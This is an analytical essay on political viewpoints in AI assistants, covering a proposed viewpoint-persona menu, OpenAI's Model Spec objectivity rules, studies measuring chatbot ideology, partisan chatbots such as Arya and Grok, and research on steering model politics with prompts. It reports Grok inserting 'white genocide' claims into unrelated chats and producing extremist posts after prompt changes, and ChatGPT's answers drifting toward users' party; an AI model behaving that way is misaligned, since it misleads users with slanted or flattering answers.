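Hall built a rough web app to see what such a choice might feel like. The user types in a political question and first gets a neutral answer from Google's Gemini. The app produces this answer by adding instructions to the question. Hall based these instructions on the guidance about politics in the system prompts of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The user can then choose from five openly ideological answers, including a libertarian one and a MAGA one.

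Each of the five personas is a prompt with simple instructions and some recommended reading. Claude helped write the prompts, and no one had to train a model. The app shows that a viewpoint menu is easy to build, but it doesn't show that the answers are good. Hall leaves the testing to companies, and wants them to find out whether people who choose a viewpoint end up better informed than people whose assistant guesses their views, and how much less they use the product.

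He also sketched three ways a real chatbot could offer the choice. Suppose a user asks whether her state should raise its minimum wage to $20 an hour.

In the first design, the assistant gives its usual neutral answer, then offers to show how a trade unionist or a free-market economist would argue the issue. The user can tap one or carry on. Hall thinks this is the simplest and least intrusive option, but it achieves little if hardly anybody taps.

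In the second, she gets two answers side by side. The trade unionist argues for the $20 minimum wage and the economist argues against it. She will almost certainly notice that both are slanted, but she has twice as much to read, and somebody has to choose the pair. These two leave out the view that each region should set its own minimum. If the assistant paired a big-city mayor with a small-town shopkeeper instead, the same question would look like a dispute between city and country.

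The third design is a marketplace of personas, where she chooses a viewpoint before she asks anything. If she picks one based on Catholic social teaching, her question about the $20 minimum wage gets a single answer, perhaps that a wage should support a family and that the state may have to step in when it doesn't. No other design makes the choice so explicit. But most conversations with assistants have nothing to do with politics, so having to choose a persona first would be a nuisance to people who came for a recipe. Hall also worries about echo chambers and about how users would remember their choice. If she picked the persona in January and asks about wages in October, she may take its answer for a neutral one. A label on every answer would help prevent that.

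The side-by-side design meets Mill's standard best of the three, and the marketplace meets it worst, even though the marketplace offers the most choice. The invitation is a reasonable compromise because everyone sees the neutral answer first.

### Who should write the personas?

Hall expects companies to be uneasy about writing personas themselves, because a respectful portrait can easily turn into a caricature that offends or misleads people.

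A caricature probably does the most harm to people who don't hold the view. If the trade unionist persona rails against greedy bosses in every answer, real trade unionists will notice the exaggeration. But a shop owner who picked that persona to find out what her staff want has nothing to compare it with, and comes away thinking unionists are sillier than they are. Short prompts like Hall's seem especially likely to produce caricatures, because they describe what sets a group apart but not much about where its members disagree or don't care.

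Hall's first suggestion is that companies work with political groups to create the personas, and tell users that they have done so. Mill would probably have approved, since he argued in *On Liberty* that people should hear an opposing case from someone who believes it and defends it in earnest, not just from a teacher who reports it. A union federation can present the case for the trade unionist persona in that way better than a software company can. But political groups also want to win, so a party that writes its own persona has good reason to leave out its internal quarrels. And many viewpoints, such as distrust of both parties, have no organisation that could write for them.

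A marketplace open to third parties would deal with that last problem, since rival libertarians could each publish their own persona. But the company would have to rank the personas, and most people would presumably choose from the top of the list. One reader of Hall's essay proposed handing the whole job to an outside body, ideally an ethics institute. This would shift the burden from the company, although the company would still choose the outside body.

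If a company writes personas in-house, Hall suggests tying each one to the published texts and speeches of a well-known political figure. Users could then check an answer about wages against what the politician has said. This approach works less well on questions the politician has never addressed, where the model has to extrapolate.

Whoever writes a political persona should not be the only judge of it. A union federation could write one and the company could publish the full text, but it would make sense to ask ordinary union members, including some who dislike the federation's leaders, whether its answers reflect their views.

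### OpenAI's promise of customisation

OpenAI proposed something similar less than three months after it released ChatGPT. The company's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) announced an upgrade that would let users "easily customize" the assistant, under the heading "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds". OpenAI accepted that this meant allowing output that other people, including its own staff, might strongly disagree with. It warned that extreme customisation could lead to sycophantic AIs that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". But it thought that setting all the limits itself, or building one system for everybody, would break its commitment to avoid concentrating power. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI had not said when the upgrade would come.

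The settings OpenAI introduced mostly let users choose ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) described new settings for the traits a user wants ChatGPT to have, how it should talk, and any rules it should follow, alongside an objective default on politics. A January 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists base style, tone, warmth and emoji use among the options in the personalisation menu. A user who wants libertarian answers can ask for them in her instructions, but she has to think of this herself and write the persona.

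OpenAI also promised in 2023 to seek public input on its defaults and limits, and it has partly done so. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

### What the rules allow now

Those rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions at five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next are system rules, which only OpenAI can change, then instructions from developers who build on its models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear.

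OpenAI put "Assume an objective point of view" at the user level, so users and developers can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. The model should answer as a trade unionist if a user asks it to, but it should stay objective if she has only complained about her boss for six months. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". This rule is very close to Hall's principle that users should declare a viewpoint.

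OpenAI's rules also give users wide latitude in what they can ask for. The first Model Spec, published in May 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's defaults, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. By October 2025, the rules required the model to argue when a user asked it to, for example by writing "Taxes are bad. Change my mind". They also required it to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader if asked, although OpenAI's sample answer mentions the millions of deaths. Neither users nor developers could override some rules in the February 2025 version, including bans on helping with targeted political manipulation and violent extremist agendas, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz.

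The weak point is that users may not be able to see a developer's instructions. In one example from the October 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the rules call for a plain "No", followed by the argument against it. OpenAI acknowledges that this user may not know that anyone has changed the default. It is stricter about ChatGPT itself. Third parties who customise ChatGPT must not introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. Hall's proposal would require a label in both cases.

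OpenAI kept this arrangement when it revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the model can take a side when asked. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

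A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. The model is therefore supposed to learn a user's other preferences from her history, but not her preferred political slant. It is hard for a model to separate the two, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's party when memory was on. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

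Anthropic's published guidance leads to a similar result. Claude is neutral by default, unless a user asks for one side's case or a business configures it differently. The two companies differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. A user can look up in OpenAI's rules whether her instruction outranks the objective default, while Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgment.

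So the leading developers already permit most of what Hall wants, but users have to know to ask for it. His menu would add labels, vetted personas, and a reminder that other viewpoints exist.

### Which positions get on the menu?

One objection is that someone still has to decide which positions users can choose from. A reader of Hall's essay asked where the five viewpoints in his app had come from, and why they left out old-school Republicans, social democrats and Greens.

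This complaint is fair, but it applies at least as much to an assistant that tries to set out every side. A menu also makes omissions easier to see, because a Green would notice at once that there was no Green option.

The same reader suggested a button that shows more options and a box where people describe their politics in their own words, such as "social progressive but economic conservative". The box answers most of the objection, since no one has to pick the nearest label. It also brings back the risk of caricature, because the model would be generating a persona that nobody has checked. A company could offer both and mark answers based on these descriptions as unchecked, but it would still control which options people see first and set the outer limits.

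The harder decision is which questions should offer users a choice of political answers. Offering conservative and progressive answers on what causes climate change would treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. OpenAI's position is not entirely clear. It has said that ChatGPT's personal settings don't change the facts, but its March 2026 explanation allows for a user who explicitly wants "a different factual stance".

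A sensible rule would let a persona change which values it argues from and what it emphasises, but not what it reports as true. The persona wouldn't sound quite like the people it represents, because people on every side base some of their views partly on mistaken facts, which it wouldn't repeat. That seems acceptable when users can see from the label whose values they are getting. On the $20 minimum wage, the trade unionist and the free-market economist would have to give the same range of estimates for lost jobs, but could then argue about whether higher pay for everyone else justifies the losses.

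## The case for many assistants with different politics

A company that offers several political viewpoints still chooses which ones to include. Someone who distrusts OpenAI's neutral answer about wages has little reason to trust OpenAI's libertarian persona, and may prefer an assistant from a company run by libertarians. On this view, assistants should be like newspapers. No single paper has to print every opinion on the minimum wage, because readers can buy another paper. Rival editors also have a strong incentive to point out each other's mistakes.

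This argument is most persuasive if neutrality is out of reach. If every assistant takes on its maker's politics, a country with one dominant assistant gets one company's politics presented as neutral, whereas ten assistants would at least give people a choice. The main evidence that assistants do take on their makers' politics comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They also appeal to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who rejects neutrality as an ideal and defends "agonistic pluralism", a model of democracy in which rival views compete openly and nobody pretends that the conflict has gone away.

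### Do models share their makers' politics?

In November and December 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They made ordinary requests and looked for attitudes in the replies, rather than giving the models a political questionnaire.

In one example, Buyl and colleagues prompt Claude with "Tell me about Edward Snowden," and Claude writes a short biography. They then paste the biography into a new conversation and ask Claude what the biography's writer probably thinks of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude answers "neutral". The researchers also compared each biography with Wikipedia's summary to catch models that had confused one person with another.

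The researchers labelled each person's politics using 61 tags adapted from a scheme that political scientists use for party manifestos. The tags included support for the European Union and opposition to it. If a model describes the EU's supporters more warmly than other models do, it counts as relatively pro-EU. Every result is a comparison of this kind, so the researchers did not have to define a neutral position.

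The models' ratings differed a great deal by region. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, and Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly favoured Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders.

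Models from the same country differed too. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes, while Grok was relatively favourable to supporters of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suspect that these two differ because Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

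The paper's title claims more than the study's design can show. Models from different places clearly differ, but Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, and language is hard to separate from region. Waight (2026) argues that state control of the media already affects commercial models through their training data. If so, a company could produce a model that favours its government without intending to. The American results also fit the title poorly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came out close to Grok, yet it seems unlikely that all three companies share Elon Musk's worldview. The study tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Grok 1.5, so newer models may take different positions.

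The newspaper argument is stronger if a model's politics come from its maker's choices, because each new company can then add a new political perspective. But ten companies might sell models with much the same views if those views come mostly from text that everybody trains on.

Buyl and colleagues think people should consider a model's ideology when they choose one, much as they consider its price. They distrust laws that demand neutrality, since a government can define neutrality to suit itself, and prefer rules that require openness about design choices and prevent monopolies. They add that the diversity they found would be healthy under Mouffe's theory. But Mouffe also wants opponents to confront each other as legitimate adversaries. If trade unionists consult one assistant and shop owners another, and neither group sees the other's answers, the assistants offer a range of views but create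 little of that confrontation.

### What the makers promise

Gab, a far-right social network, makes the most openly partisan of these products. Its chief executive, Andrew Torba, wrote in a 2023 blog post reported on by Thalen, "We need to start building a based AI". "Based" is online slang for holding unfashionable, usually right-wing, opinions without apology. Torba complained that every existing system had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", a complaint that is antisemitic as well as conservative. Gab now offers a model called Arya, which it describes as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". *Gab AI*, a critical account by Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, quotes a promotional email in which Torba boasted that Arya was the only model that reliably scored as right-wing on the political compass.

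Another of Torba's remarks is a better argument for competition. According to The Jerusalem Post, he wrote that most people "believe whatever the AI model tells them is true". If that is even partly true, whoever controls the dominant assistant has a great deal of influence, and people who disagree with its owner have good reason to want another. The remark is an equally good reason to worry about Arya, since its users would be just as likely to believe what it tells them.

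Musk has promoted Grok as "anti-woke", but his company officially says it is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking". Brookings counts Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, among the attempts to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck has announced George AI, which he says has an "electric fence" to keep out contamination. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, describes a pattern in which someone accuses existing systems of bias, builds a rival, and calls the rival unbiased.

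The New Republic is unsympathetic to these companies, but the pattern fits Grok and George AI fairly well. The pattern is also a problem for the comparison with newspapers, which depends on readers knowing a paper's politics. Arya's politics are obvious to its users, but someone who picks Grok because it is "truth-seeking" is getting the same promise of objectivity that OpenAI makes.

### Two quizzes and seven chatbots

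In autumn 2025 Brookings tested whether the alternative products had different politics. It gave ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Arya and Truth Search two quizzes. The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 statements and places them on economic and social scales. Pew's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked every question three times in a fresh chat and scored the most common answer.

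Arya was conservative, as Gab advertises. It came out as a "faith and flag conservative" on Pew's quiz and as the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both scales of the other quiz. Most of the chatbots either refused to rate the two parties out of 100 or gave each of them 50, but Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. However, its answers varied on 34 of the 80 questions, and it sometimes gave three different answers to the same question. It also garbled the options, writing "ly agreeStrong" for "Strongly agree". Brookings scored the most frequent answer to each question and acknowledges that this hides the inconsistency.

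Truth Search scored left of centre on both quizzes, even though it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. The citations often had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, the sources included an article about Trump at the United Nations and another about the Chinese Communist Party. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search engine. Brookings found little sign that anyone had retrained the underlying model, so Truth Social seems to have changed which sources are cited without changing the answers much.

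Grok scored clearly further to the right on the Political Compass Test than it had in *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, with no meaningful shift since Trump returned to office.

Only one of the three alternatives was conservative throughout, and it was unreliable. A consistently conservative model is possible, since Rozado's experimental RightWingGPT came out as consistently conservative on several measures. The companies behind the alternatives may lack the skill or the money to build one, or may not want to go that far.

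### The retuning of Grok

Grok's split result followed months of changes to its instructions. The version on Musk's social network X follows a system prompt that its developer, called xAI at the time, can rewrite in minutes. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

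xAI's leadership drove the later changes to Grok. In June, Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also instructed it to assume some media information was biased, and that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction after Grok produced extremist posts, but restored it a week later.

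Musk also objected when Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. He promised to fix the answer by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns (WUSF, 2025).

The New York Times measured the effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Its reporters put the questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates that xAI had used for Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but said with the July prompt that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

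By July 11 more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could change what Grok said about a subject that annoyed him, but he evidently could not shift all its politics in one direction by rewriting a prompt.

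Brookings attributes the change in Grok mainly to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. But the Times found that swapping one prompt for another was enough to shift many answers, which suggests the prompt was responsible. The Times also tested a business version without X's instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

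Newspaper owners interfere too, but everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page, so rivals can see a change in its political line and mock it. Grok's users each saw only their own answers. The public knows about the retuning mostly because Musk often announced it and reporters had the old prompts.

### The Washington Post's test

A newer test found even less difference between the brands. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked six models more than two dozen political questions through their APIs, with a limit of 30 words per answer. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both.

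OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%, including on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, where no other model offered an argument in favour. The models marketed to conservatives also leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 50% of Arya's answers and 40% of Grok 4.3's were one-sidedly left, close to the 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers were one-sidedly left than one-sidedly right. One exception was trans rights, on which Grok gave only the conservative side, in line with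 Musk's public position.

The 30-word limit had a large effect. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and then removed the restrictions one at a time. The last row leaves out questions where few Republicans hold the supposedly right-leaning view or few Democrats hold the left-leaning one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
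|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Much of the one-sidedness therefore came from the test, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left. Under the fairest conditions, a stricter scoring method placed 67% of its answers at least slightly left of centre, though only 11% were solidly left. The post did not cover Arya or Grok. Their figures would probably also fall if they had more room to write, but giving both sides more often would make them balanced rather than conservative.

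### Why the tests disagree about Arya

Brookings found Arya to be the most conservative chatbot it tested. About nine months later, the *Post* found that it leaned left by 12 to 1. Both findings can be right, because the two organizations gave Arya different tasks and may have tested different systems under the same name.

The system prompt is probably the main reason Brookings and the *Post* got different results for Arya. Brookings used the paid version, which presumably included Gab's instructions. The *Post* used the API with its own system prompt, which may have replaced Gab's. WIRED reported in 2024, in an article reproduced on downes.ca, that Gab had written Arya's opinions into its instructions. If Gab still does this, the *Post* may have tested Arya with most of its conservatism removed. Grok also sounded much like its rivals without X's instructions. Gab did not respond to the *Post*,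 so this remains a guess.

The form of the questions also matters. On a forced-choice quiz, even a crude instruction to be conservative will often produce the conservative answer, but a short answer in the model's own words needs arguments, which may come from its original training. The *Post*'s scoring also made Arya look more left-wing than it is on some topics. For instance, few American conservatives want to ban labour unions, so opposing a ban is not a distinctly left-wing position.

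Gab may also have changed the model between autumn 2025 and June 2026. Running both sets of questions on Gab's own site and through the API in the same week would test this.

Users care about the product they open, so Brookings' result is the better guide to what Gab's customers were getting in 2025. The *Post*'s result is more useful for judging how deeply a partisan assistant differs from a mainstream one. If a partisan assistant is just a mainstream one with a paragraph of added instructions, competitors can copy it in an afternoon, and users can do the same by typing in the instructions themselves.

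The best support for the view came later, when Grok and GPT made opposite picks in Convovo's midterm experiment. This shows that two major products differ politically, although Grok's picks may depend on web search. Neither company advertises its model as partisan, so a voter who relied on one of them would have had no label showing which way it leaned.

### Polarisation and power

Rozado objects that assistants with different politics could divide a country further. People would tend to choose the one that agrees with them, hear fewer opposing arguments and become surer of what they already thought. In January 2025 he expected such assistants to become easier to build as open models improved and fine-tuning got cheaper. Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives for the same reason. Both would rather have developers try harder to be neutral.

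The objection depends on people choosing an assistant for its politics and then being influenced by it. The way people choose newspapers gives some reason to expect that they would choose assistants for their politics too. But most people use an assistant mainly for work, homework or recipes, and may choose whichever is best at those. A conservative might then use a left-leaning model all day because it writes better code.

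The usual reply is that a single default concentrates power. Buyl and colleagues warn that when one or a few models dominate, the texts available to everyone may shift towards those models' politics, since people use them to write as well as to read. Rozado concedes part of this. He worries that a slant shared by every assistant would make opinion more uniform and leave society with fewer ideas for solving its problems. It could also polarise the public between people who trust AI and people who regard it as a tool of manipulation.

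This reply has merit, but the existing partisan products do little to spread power. Blue Square Alliance counted about 92,000 posts on X that tagged Gab's chatbot in its first few weeks there in the summer of 2025. Users had tagged Grok in more than 44 million since March. At that size, Gab can't polarise a country or act as a check on OpenAI. Grok is large enough to do both, but it gives power over political answers to one more owner, not to its users. Companies that build on another company's model, as Truth Social did, leave much of the power with the supplier.

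Competition also corrects errors less well among AI assistants than among newspapers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. Newspapers can read and rebut each other's false stories, but chatbot companies don't see the answers their rivals give, and users have no particular reason to ask a second assistant.

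Buyl and colleagues suggest a public dashboard where people could compare the politics of different models. It would have to test the apps people use, with their hidden instructions and web search in place, and repeat the tests often, because a rating of Grok in July 2025 could have been out of date within a week.

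## How far instructions can move a model's politics

Much of Arya's and Grok's politics seems to come from a few paragraphs of hidden instructions. Each persona in Hall's viewpoint menu is also only a prompt. Steering is any deliberate change to the viewpoint a model expresses, and instructions are the easiest way to do it because they leave the model itself unchanged and anyone can swap them in a second. If instructions can produce every position users want, nobody needs to train a conservative or socialist model. Otherwise, a menu built from prompts will have gaps.

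### Four ways to ask one question

If a researcher simply asks a model whether the minimum wage should rise, the answer shows the model's default stance.

She can add an ideological label by telling the model to answer as a right-wing person would. The model then has to infer right-wing views on wages from whatever it learned in training.

A user can also supply a persona, such as a right-leaning woman who owns a restaurant in rural Ohio and employs six teenagers. This gives the model more information, because her business and staff, as well as her politics, bear on how she would answer.

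Finally, she can show the model example answers. Before the wage question, she lists three other political questions with the answers filled in: yes to school vouchers, no to stricter background checks for gun buyers, and no to universal public healthcare. She never names an ideology, but after three conservative answers the model will probably predict a fourth.

Any of these instructions can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. To compare the results, most researchers use a forced-choice test, usually the Political Compass Test. Its economic scale runs from left (−10) to right (+10), and its social scale from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

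### 200,000 personas

For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 personas from a public collection. These are short descriptions of invented people, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy and a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Seven open models, which anyone can download, answered all 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each persona.

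The models then took the test twice more with a political label added to every description. A retired Olympic athlete became "a right leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete" in one round and a left-leaning libertarian one in the other. Over the three rounds, seven models responded to 62 statements as each of 200,000 personas, giving about 260 million answers. The software blocked every output except four degrees of agreement and disagreement, so the models couldn't refuse or hedge.

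Each completed test gives one point on the compass. To measure how much of the compass a model can reach, Bernardelle and colleagues laid a grid over it and counted the cells that contained at least one point:

coverage = occupied cells / all cells

If a model's personas landed in 56 cells of a 400-cell grid, its coverage would be 14%. A cell counts the same whether it holds one persona or 50,000, so coverage shows how far some personas can move a model but is a poor guide to where most of them end up.

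The table gives coverage without political labels, then the average shift each label caused. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or towards authority.

| Model | Coverage | Right-authoritarian label: economic, social | Left-libertarian label: economic, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | +1.59, +1.36 | +2.83, −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | 17% | +1.82, +1.83 | +1.12, −1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | +1.42, +2.66 | +0.68, −1.25 |
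| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | +4.52, +3.71 | −0.74, −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | +5.55, +6.88 | −1.77, −2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | +5.20, +6.87 | −0.90, −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | +4.67, +7.18 | −1.02, −1.90 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. Coverage ranges from 14% to 35% in the small models and from 37% to 49% in the large ones. Size isn't the only factor, since the large Qwen model's coverage is only slightly higher than the small Llama's. Developers may also train their large and small models differently.

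Large models probably cover more political positions because they make better use of the persona description. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found good evidence for this in eight newer open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. It measured the share of a model's answers that pointed in the direction its persona called for. A model that ignored the content of the statements would score 0.50.

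The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 0.50 for every persona on both scales. Its answers cancelled out and left it near the centre, so an ordinary audit might have classified it as moderate. The larger Gemma 3 12B started at −2.73 on the economic scale, moved to −7.42 as a Marxist and reached +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Detailed personas moved the larger models further than short labels did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

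A persona can shift a model's politics even without a political label. In Bernardelle and colleagues' test, personas with business backgrounds landed further right than average, and those connected with history landed further left. The history personas were more likely to agree, for example, that land shouldn't be bought and sold. Some descriptions contained political hints, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so occupation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that gives its assistant a "shopkeeper" persona for nonpolitical reasons may also be changing the assistant's politics.

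### Why models seem to move right more easily

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both scales. The left-libertarian label had weaker effects, and it moved three of the four small models right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved further right when told to be left-leaning than when told to be right-leaning. A possible reason is that "libertarian" in American politics usually refers to supporters of free markets, and a small model may have given that word more weight than "left leaning", but Bernardelle and colleagues did not test this.

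For the large models, much of the difference comes from where the personas started. Most personas without a label were already in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, so a left-libertarian label could not move them as far.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested how far instructions could move the politics of seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, in May 2026. They wrote 12 personas, covering four political directions at three strengths. Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, telling the model what "you believe". The models answered 70 questions on scales from 0 to 100, ten times under each persona and ten times without one.

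The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. But the left-wing persona brought them closer to its target, 8 points away compared with 11. The models moved further right because they started further from the right-wing target, so the larger shift does not show that they adopt right-wing positions more readily.

Bućan and colleagues also use the models' starting point to explain the shifts on authority, but it explains less there. On a scale from 0 for full authority to 100 for full liberty, the models started at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 of the 56 points available towards authority, or roughly 89%, while the libertarian persona moved them 29 of the 44 points available towards liberty, or about 67%. So the models moved further towards authority even allowing for their starting point.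 The wording of the personas might account for this, because it is hard to write a "radical" libertarian and a "hardline" authoritarian who are equally extreme.

More extreme wording doesn't always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers as a revolutionary leftist than as the next milder persona.

### When labels barely work

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, got nearly the opposite result from system prompts. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. In one experiment, the system prompt told the model to take a left-wing or right-wing position. In another, it also described that side's views on nine topics, such as immigration and gun control. Neither prompt changed most models' answers much, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The main exceptions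 were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and, oddly, the tiny Gemma 2 2B.

Example answers worked better. Bianchi and colleagues put four political questions, already answered from the left or the right, in the user's message before the real question. With these examples, most models shifted substantially on economic freedom, but less on personal freedom. The shift grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

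Bianchi and colleagues then reversed all 200 questions, and the results cast doubt on many of these shifts. Suppose a model says yes to "Should the state abolish the minimum wage?" after seeing free-market examples. If it has adopted a free-market view, it should say no to "Should the state keep a minimum wage?" On the reversed questions, most models shifted even more than before, but in the wrong direction. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models kept behaving as expected.

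Bianchi and colleagues suspect that some models had been trained on similar questionnaires and recognised them. A habit of answering yes, or no, regardless of the question could also produce a reversal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports one such habit. When tested on 48 Swiss referendums, Grok voted yes in only three, which the researchers attribute to an aversion to change rather than to ideology. Anyone who tests steering with yes-or-no questions needs to ask each one again with the wording reversed.

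In a final experiment, Bianchi and colleagues mixed original and reversed questions, gave nine examples, and repeated the experiment in six languages. GPT-5 mini and nano moved on both scales in every language. Most other models moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved at all in English. The same Llama model shifted by five points on economics and nearly seven on authority when Bernardelle and colleagues labelled its personas.

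The results differ partly because the instructions differ. Bernardelle and colleagues put the persona in the same message as the statement, directly before the answer, and told the model to respond from that person's perspective. In Bianchi and colleagues' system-prompt experiments, four unpolitical example questions with random answers, such as whether people should take off their shoes indoors, came between the label and the real question. The examples were meant to teach the answer format, but they also gave the model a recent pattern with no politics in it.

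Bućan and colleagues put their personas in the system prompt and got very large shifts, so placement there can't be the whole problem. But their persona paragraphs were longer, and they used newer models and no distracting examples.

The choice of questions probably affects the results as well. Bianchi and colleagues' questions measure views on freedom, which left and right don't always disagree about. One is whether all voluntary sports should be legal, no matter how violent. A model that followed its instructions perfectly might give the same answer from both sides, and the experiment would count this as a failure to adapt.

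Llama's failure in the final experiment needs a different explanation, since the model had to infer the politics from examples alone, and some of them were poor clues. In one, the left-wing side denied religious institutions the right to refuse to perform same-sex weddings, although many people on the left would let them refuse. Asking a model outright for a socialist answer will work better than hinting at one.

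### What the newer commercial models can do

Bućan and colleagues calculated that, when models were explicitly instructed to adopt a persona, the choice of persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% on social tradition and progress. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite ends of the spectrum. The model figure is more informative, because it would have been higher if a model had kept to its default positions or refused to adopt a persona.

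DeepSeek's model moved 38 points on average under the four extreme political personas and 4 points under a persona of similar length with no political content, so length alone did not cause the movement.

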